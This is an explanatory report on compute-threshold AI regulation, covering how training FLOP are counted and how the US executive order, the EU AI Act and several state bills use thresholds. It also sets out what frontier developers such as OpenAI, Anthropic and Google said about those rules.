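# Frontier AI developers' positions on compute-threshold regulation

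## What a compute threshold is and how laws use it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty or presumption applies to the model's developer. Compute thresholds became prominent in October 2023, when a United States executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25, and California and New York have since included thresholds in state laws. These rules target frontier developers, the small group of companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta (Llama).

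Frontier AI developers have supported some compute-threshold rules, opposed others and recently drafted a few themselves. Every such rule combines a threshold with a duty that applies above it, and a company's reaction is easy to misread because it may object to either part while accepting the other. For example, a company can accept a threshold of 10^26 operations but oppose the liability attached to it.

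### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers rate their hardware in FLOP per second, which is a speed, and even careful policy papers confuse the two measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the conversion with an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

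Nobody tallies the operations one by one. For a language model, a developer can get close with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments of the training text). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

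Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, the company's largest model at the time: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total. It is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American 10^26, so one model can be subject to the heaviest EU duties while falling well below the American threshold. Disagreements over how to estimate compute would not change this. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, accepts estimates within 30 percent in its guidelines for model providers, and an error of that size in either direction would put Llama 3.1 405B between about 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

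A model's design can change its compute count more than rounding does. Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters to process every token. Many other models use a "mixture of experts", which processes each token with only some of the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the active parameters in these models. If Meta had trained a model of the same total size on the same text, but with a tenth of its parameters active, the count would have been 3.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold.

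A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak actually achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model takes 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each rated at 989 trillion operations a second. At half of peak speed, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission lets providers choose either method if they document their assumptions.

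Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, the long first run over a large body of text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and this was reasonable in early 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry observers who put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total, with the share expected to rise as developers rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

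Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider close to the systemic-risk threshold should count nearly all computation that adds to the model's abilities. That includes generating private synthetic training data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its definition does not mention synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that such differences could leave a model covered in one jurisdiction and exempt in another, and could tempt developers to keep their totals just under the threshold. The differences decide whether a model at about 9 × 10^25 operations crosses a 10^26 threshold, but they don't matter for one as far from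 it as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why legislators chose compute

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers have a usable estimate of a model's compute before training starts. A large run uses tens of thousands of chips, and Heim and Koessler point out that companies have to budget for it in advance. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes, regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but developers often discover that only after training or release.

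Compute is also easy to measure, since the developer already has the information needed to calculate it. In principle, a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Outside checking is harder when the developer owns its data centers, because no outside provider can confirm the figure.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and most start-ups without a separate exemption. But as prices fall, more developers cross a fixed threshold each year.

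Compute thresholds make sense only if training compute is related to danger. The link comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, which tends to go with greater capability. Critics call compute a poor proxy for risk, and that dispute was most intense over the EU threshold.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria reflect the practical case for compute and favor it, and the department will have to weigh any replacement against them.

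### What a threshold does in law

The least demanding use of a compute threshold is to trigger a reporting requirement. Under the 2023 executive order, a company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about its plans, its measures to protect the model and the results of its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order required companies to report the tests they ran but did not require them to run any.

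The EU threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. The Act formally regulates capability and uses compute as evidence of it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as of July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. If that argument fails, the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

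The Commission's guidelines add two compute tests. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold.

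American state laws mostly use the threshold to define who is covered, and they often add a second test. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train one of the largest models in the world and have only the basic duties.

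SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined its 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the cost requirement as a response to concern about falling compute prices. If a 10^26 run costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the cost requirement would have been the stricter of the two tests from the start.

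Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the cruder the measure behind a threshold, the less burdensome and final the requirement it triggers should be. Requiring a report based on a FLOP count is easy to defend, but restricting a model's release on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. They would base decisions about restricting release on closer tests of the model.

### Triggers other than compute

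Those closer tests can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning that it can do something dangerous, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute and capability thresholds as complements, with compute used to identify models that need scrutiny and capability results as a better guide to what to do with them. SB 53 already combines the two. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have a safety framework, and the framework must describe the capability thresholds that the company uses. The companies' plans rely mainly on capability thresholds, in some cases alongside effective compute, a measure of compute adjusted for better algorithms.

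A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, but it has practical problems as a legal trigger. Someone has to run good tests, and the results arrive late. A developer that tests badly might never find out that the law covers it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead of the model, using a measure such as total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing. This avoids most of the accounting puzzles above, and it suits duties that have little to do with any single model, like guarding research secrets or watching for sabotage by insiders. Unlike California's revenue test, a spending trigger would cover a rich laboratory with no customers. It would not cover a cheap model from a small company, however capable the model was. Michigan's H.B. 4668 comes close to this approach. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison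 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the bill would apply where a developer spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on its models within a year, with no FLOP figure.

### The main instruments

| Instrument | Date | Compute threshold | Second test | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Report plans, security and red-team results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
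| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Law since August 2024 | Over 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider may rebut | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Over 10^26 operations | Compute cost of at least $100 million | Safety plan and reasonable care against critical harms | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
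| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Enacted |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | 2025–26 session | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Still a bill in June 2026 |

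Illinois also belongs in this group. Governor JB Pritzker signed its SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies it as the only American law that requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. In Congress, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's June report, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

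Whether a law sets its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 makes a large difference to who is covered. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above 10^26. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more lay between the two thresholds. These are minimum figures, because frontier developers now seldom publish parameter and token counts as Meta did, and Epoch can list only the models for which it has an estimate.

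The gap is also short in time. Training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that rate the training compute of the largest models grows tenfold in about twenty months. The EU threshold has not changed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

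### What counts as a company's position

In the sections that follow, a company's position means a letter or statement that the company signed or published under its own name. A trade association's letter is evidence only of the association's view, even if OpenAI, Google or Meta is a member, because associations write for many members and readers can seldom tell from a letter which member wanted which part.

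The same caution applies to claims about what "industry" thinks. CSIS, for example, reports that industry thought the outside-evaluation clause in the EU's code of practice went beyond the AI Act. That does not show what Anthropic or Google DeepMind thought of the clause, and the companies disagreed often enough that guessing would be unsafe. Where a company has no known statement, this report records its silence and does not treat it as consent or opposition.

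## The 2023 United States executive order and its reporting duty

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the federal government about their largest AI projects, which it identified by compute thresholds. A few months earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had gone further and proposed licenses for the most powerful models. Both considered capability a more accurate or more durable trigger than compute.

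### What developers asked for in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers of such models would have to test them before release, with outside help, and publish the results. The written testimony contains no compute figure. At the hearing, Altman said that a compute threshold would be the easiest to define but would have to change as algorithms improved, and that a capability threshold would be harder to define but more accurate.

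Altman also saw chips as a means of enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records his answer to a question about how any American agency could deal with AI from abroad. He said the United States could set workable international standards because there were few competitive chips and the US government had power over the companies involved. That argument holds whether the legal trigger is compute or capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, wanted the law to apply to the use of AI, an approach that needs no training threshold.

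Later that month, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published "Governance of superintelligence". They proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. They also wanted companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold to be exempt from licenses and audits.

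Microsoft's blueprint, *Governing AI*, also from May 2023, proposed licenses for "highly capable" models and for the data centers that run them. Microsoft called training compute a workable but imperfect proxy for capability, and one unlikely to last as algorithms became more efficient. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would last longer but be much harder to write.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks and protect model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model. The commitments applied to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They set no numerical threshold, and each company judged for itself whether a new model qualified. Lawfare lists these commitments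 among the steps that led to the executive order. The order covered much of the same ground but added a numerical threshold and made reporting compulsory.

### What section 4.2 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. It defined these models mostly by capability. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

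Nobody can apply a test like that to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore told the Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting, and it supplied compute thresholds to use in the meantime:

| What a company had to report | Interim threshold | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | $70 million of computing |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | $70,000 of computing |
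| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips |

The dollar figures use Heim and Koessler's price for a 10^26 run, and the chip count uses the H100's rated speed. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days. At half speed, which is more realistic, it would need a little over three weeks. The general and cluster thresholds therefore describe projects of similar size. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, so a university laboratory could afford to cross it.

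Developers had to report their training plans, including how they protected the training process from attack; who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected; and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report any results it had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models. Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report large training runs by foreign customers.

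The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry to support the national defense. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that this was controversial because agencies had mostly used section 705 of the act for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI industry in 1994, while Biden used it for continuous reporting. Prominent Republicans called that unlawful, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, later argued that the act was an emergency law and there was no emergency. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the legal objection was weak, because the act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and presidents of both parties had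 used it well beyond arms production.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward" in governing AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta made no known statement at the time about the 10^26 figure itself.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce collected its first answers through a mandatory survey sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024, regulation identifier number 0694-AJ55). Each quarter, a company would first email BIS a short notice if it was conducting any training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15.

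BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. The questions would have to cover the three subjects in the order and anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security, but BIS could also ask about other subjects. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

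BIS justified the reporting duty on grounds of military supply. Makers of weapons, satellites and security software were starting to build AI into their products, so BIS said the government needed to know which models American companies could provide, how reliable they were and how easily an enemy could tamper with them. BIS also wanted early warning of dangerous capabilities that an adversary might use.

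The notice requirement depended only on compute, and the follow-up questions addressed danger. This fits Heim and Koessler's advice to attach light requirements to crude measures, since the developer of a large training run would have to complete some paperwork, but nothing in the proposal let BIS stop the run.

The proposal kept the 10^26 figure but raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data center, and left biological models to a separate survey. It counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as "training", but the threshold applied to a single "training run", and the proposal did not make clear whether a company had to add the stages together. For example, a company that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only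 if the two were added together.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models in use fell below the model threshold. In practice, the duty therefore applied mainly to companies' plans. The first models that Epoch AI lists above 10^26 operations came out in 2025, after the order was revoked.

### How developers responded to the rule

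Anthropic and OpenAI both filed comments, which Bullock summarizes. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times, with more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the information it submitted. OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. This request would have narrowed the rule's open-ended list of questions, the part that gave BIS the most power.

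These objections are fairly mild and concern the reporting duty. Bullock mentions no request from either company to raise or replace the 10^26 threshold, and reports that no leading laboratory opposed mandatory reporting in principle. There is no known filing from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

The companies had reasons to cooperate. Bullock points out that they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. The rule would have made that sharing enforceable, with possible civil and criminal penalties, and let the government choose the questions. But it would not have delayed a release or created liability for harm. The companies' agreement to such a light duty is weak evidence of how they would react to a heavier one at the same threshold.

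Trade associations focused on the paperwork. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said its members expected more work, because a report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. The Chamber called 333 hours a maximum, but the average would be higher if there were fewer than 15 companies. It wanted annual reports, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), wanted one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer questions.

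The associations also worried about confidentiality, because the reports would describe unreleased models and the defenses around them, and the rule required companies to email their notices. The Software & Information Industry Association warned in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that encrypting an attachment offers little protection if the password is sent to the same inbox. All three associations wanted assurance that nobody could obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests.

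None of the three opposed the threshold. CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to make sure everyone counted compute consistently, and both recommended the method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to SIIA, the Forum's members agreed on principles for the calculation after the January survey. That agreement is better evidence of the developers' views than the letters, because the developers made it themselves. They were preparing to count compute in a common way, which is useful to a company that expects compute thresholds to stay, but this does not show that they liked the thresholds.

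SIIA also criticized the questions, saying BIS should ask whether a company had the right safeguards in place and focus less on whether it would "pause" development. It cautioned that outside evaluators, though useful, could rarely judge whether a model was fit for release.

### The case against the threshold, and for it

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the compute threshold but not to the government collecting information about the industry. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), it argued that compute is a poor measure of risk because a model trained with a lot of compute might be harmless while a smaller, better-designed one might be dangerous. It wanted performance-based thresholds that would change with the technology. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had already recommended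 in its July 2024 draft guidelines that risk be judged by capability.

Its main citation on this point was a paper by Sara Hooker, a researcher at the AI developer Cohere, which published the paper on its website. In the debate over the rule, this paper is the closest thing to a developer's argument against compute thresholds, but Cohere did not submit it as a comment on the rule.

The criticism of compute as a measure of risk has merit, but replacing the compute threshold with a performance threshold would have removed the advance notice that BIS wanted. The rule covered plans up to six months ahead, and nobody can measure the performance of a model that is still being planned. A performance threshold could have supplemented the compute threshold by catching smaller models after training.

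The Center also objected to the duty to report who owned and possessed a model's weights, because this may be unclear for an open-source project with many informal contributors. It wanted adjusted requirements for such projects. The problem was small in 2024 because the threshold was 10^26 operations, and informal groups of volunteers could not afford training at that scale.

Groups concerned with AI risk supported the rule, and some wanted it to require more. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* accepted compute as "an interim and evolving threshold" and quarterly reports as a reasonable schedule. It described the cost of compliance as minimal compared with the cost of training a large model. Chaudhry (2024) argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports could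 miss important events, since a model's abilities can change within days. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen behavior within a week and to include raw red-team data as well as averages, because a single extreme result may matter most where biological weapons are concerned. Chaudhry also proposed a confidential channel for workers to contact BIS and a registry of large chip clusters that officials could use to check companies' reports.

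In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested tying the frequency of reports to the typical length of a large training run. This is a more principled basis than the calendar because, if runs last three months, an annual report could describe several models that are already finished.

### Revocation and the developers' silence

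Bullock expected the reporting duty to survive unless the next administration changed course. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Another order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order. The Commerce rule was still a proposal, and there is no record of a final version. The 10^26 figure outlasted the duty because California's legislators had already copied it into SB 1047.

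The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. BIS had based its proposal on powers under that Act, which the earlier Executive Order 13603 had delegated to the Commerce Department. A developer that valued the reporting system could therefore have asked the new administration to keep it under the same statute.

There is no record that any did. The obvious occasion was early 2025, when the White House took proposals for its AI Action Plan. Accounts of the companies' submissions mostly cover other matters. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists requests for uniform federal and state rules, more electricity for data centers and stronger chip controls. Much of the argument was over the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era Commerce Department regulation that limited exports of advanced AI chips by sorting countries into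 tiers. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier and more resources for enforcing the rule's requirement that certain exported chips go only to government-certified data centers. According to Just Security, Google warned against disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies.

Anthropic did defend the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had inherited from Biden. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent in April, the company said it "strongly supports" the rule and urged the administration to preserve and strengthen it. The rule was easier to defend to Trump's officials than the reporting duty, because it was meant to keep advanced computing from China. The reporting duty fell on American companies, and Trump had just revoked the order behind it.

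Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing on American competitiveness. Fortune (2025) contrasts this appearance with his appearance in 2023, when he proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. In 2025 he said the country should keep doing what had worked. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith as urging a hands-off approach. OpenAI and Microsoft had both proposed licensing two years before. The two men's attitude to regulation in general had changed, but neither is on record as having turned against compute thresholds in particular.

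Anthropic still wanted a federal role in testing. In written answers for a House hearing in June 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, should set standards for evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It cited its August 2024 agreement, which let the center test Anthropic's models before and after release. That agreement was voluntary, as is the testing in the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026.

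## How developers argued over the EU AI Act's threshold, 2023 to 2024

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when President Biden signed the American order, and the duties under discussion were much heavier than a quarterly report. Google objected to the threshold itself, arguing that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Governor Newsom made the same argument in 2024 when he vetoed California's SB 1047.

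### How the threshold entered the Act

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, have to agree on the text. They settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use. Software for screening job applicants, for instance, counted as high-risk whatever model it relied on. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for "foundation models", large models that many different products can build on. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) explains that these duties applied regardless of risk category.

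The Commission suggested a compromise at a trilogue on October 2 and 3. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) describes it, citing a press report. Developers of all foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and developers of some models would have heavier obligations, such as third-party audits.

Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed using training compute to identify "very capable" foundation models. Its note of October 17 to the other governments, filed as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already contained most of the later mechanism. The law would presume that a model was very capable if its training compute exceeded a threshold, but the provider could rebut this when it notified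 the regulator, a new AI Office. The Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable, notably after a warning from scientists.

Another tier would cover widely used systems, those with at least 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Providers would have to submit these systems to regular testing by outside experts vetted by the Office. The Office could demand documents, bring in independent auditors and, as a last resort, suspend a model.

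Some groups outside industry also wanted a compute threshold. RCG, which works on global catastrophic risks, asked for particularly strict requirements on "frontier models", with no exemption for open-source models. It proposed that the Act initially define frontier models by compute.

According to Taylor Wessing, agreement on tiers seemed close after the trilogue of October 24. France, Germany and Italy then came out against it. The presidency tried again on November 28 with a full legal text, in a second Council of the European Union note under the same title, and the negotiators reached a political agreement in December. Several provisions changed between that draft and the final Act:

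| Provision | Draft of November 28, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 registered business users | A second presumption that puts a model in the systemic-risk tier | One criterion among several when the Commission designates a model |
| Duty to evaluate models | All general-purpose models | Systemic-risk models only |
| Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the criteria | Within two weeks of meeting them, or of learning that the model will |
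| Rebuttal by the provider | Allowed | Allowed |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

The change to the evaluation duty made the threshold more important. The November draft required developers to evaluate their general-purpose models regardless of compute, whereas in the final Act the 10^25 presumption largely determines which developers must do so.

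The draft's threshold of 10^26 matched the one in the American order, signed four weeks earlier, and no known model had reached it. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler named four models above 10^25, using an official figure for Inflection-2 and estimates for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, therefore made the rule apply to models already in use.

The Commission said at a press briefing that it had chosen 10^25 to capture the current generation of frontier models, and that legislators had not discussed whether the rule would cover GPT-4 or Gemini, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Techzine reports a similar assurance, that the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind". These statements are consistent only if officials picked the number and legislators did not ask which models it would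 cover.

The Commission called 10^25 an "initial threshold". Article 51 requires it to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, as developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware occur. It does so by delegated act, which lets it change details of a law itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The presidency had preferred implementing acts, which involve the member states more closely.

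Heim and Koessler find the reference to hardware puzzling because better chips let more companies cross the threshold but, unlike better algorithms, don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations any more capable. They also note that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Since those models keep improving, Heim and Koessler think the compute threshold should change too.

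### Google's paper of October 2023

Google responded to the proposed tiers in a position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The company preferred to have no tiers and to regulate general-purpose AI only when it was used for a high-risk purpose. If legislators insisted on a tier for the models themselves, Google wanted them to define it by performance.

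Google called compute, training data and user numbers "unsuitable to determine risk". It accepted that larger-scale models tend to be more capable, but only when the model's design, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers constantly change all three. It cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models that perform surprisingly well, and mentioned models that learn from the outputs of larger ones.

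Google then described two hypothetical models trained with the same number of FLOP. One developer checks the data for bias and errors and tests the model before and after release, while the other does much less, so the first model is safer. Google added that a model built with limited compute might be dangerous and still fall outside the rules.

It treated user numbers similarly. A model with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another model for trivial tasks. Also, nobody knows the number of users until after release.

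Google proposed testing what models can do instead: "Think of crash tests for cars instead of assessing details of their production." Unlike a compute count, a test of the finished model reflects the safety measures its developer has added. But Google conceded that such tests were not well established and that any written into the Act would soon be out of date. It therefore wanted the Act to state only the general objective of addressing new risks from new capabilities, and to leave the rest, including the tests that determined which models were in scope, to voluntary codes "or similar fora."

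That request is harder to defend than the criticism of compute. If a voluntary code defines which models the law covers, developers who help write it also help decide whether the law applies to them. Google wanted experts and regulators to take part, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Google's paper is also inconsistent about how well performance tests measure risk. Its summary calls them the closest approximation of risk, but the paper later describes capability measures as "not representative of risk", because a less capable model may be more dangerous if people use it in a sensitive setting or can remove its safety filters. By Google's account, then, performance is also a proxy for risk, though a better one than compute.

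Google also objected to the duties themselves, and these objections would have applied even if a performance threshold had replaced the compute threshold. It opposed mandatory external testing before and after release, citing trade secrets, a shortage of qualified testers and the risk that one tester would see several competitors' confidential information. It warned that publishing the vulnerabilities testers found could put people at risk. Google would have accepted internal red-teaming and disclosure of its methods, but not of the results. It also considered any general requirement to test products before launch disproportionate.

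### Other developers and three governments

The German developer Aleph Alpha rejected the compute threshold but accepted the idea of tiers. On October 24, the day of the trilogue, it and two other companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories said that a compute figure would need constant updating and be easy to get around. They also claimed that FLOP had no correlation with capabilities. This went further than Google's criticism and is wrong, because scaling laws describe such a relationship. The signatories also confused total operations with operations per second.

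Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories proposed regulating open and closed models differently. A developer that published its model, documentation of the risks and a guide to responsible use would have only basic duties. A developer that kept its model closed would need regular testing by vetted outsiders before release and checks by independent auditors afterwards. Google called much the same duties unworkable, and the proposal would have imposed them on the closed models of companies like Google and OpenAI. The proposal is an obviously flawed way to find dangerous models, because a small closed model would need outside testing while the largest open model would not, even though nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

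Mistral, a French start-up, objected to the cost of complying with the Act's duties. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center on foundation models, mapped the parties' positions on December 1 and described Mistral as having "loudly raised concerns" about the burden. Mistral is not known to have said at the time where the threshold should be.

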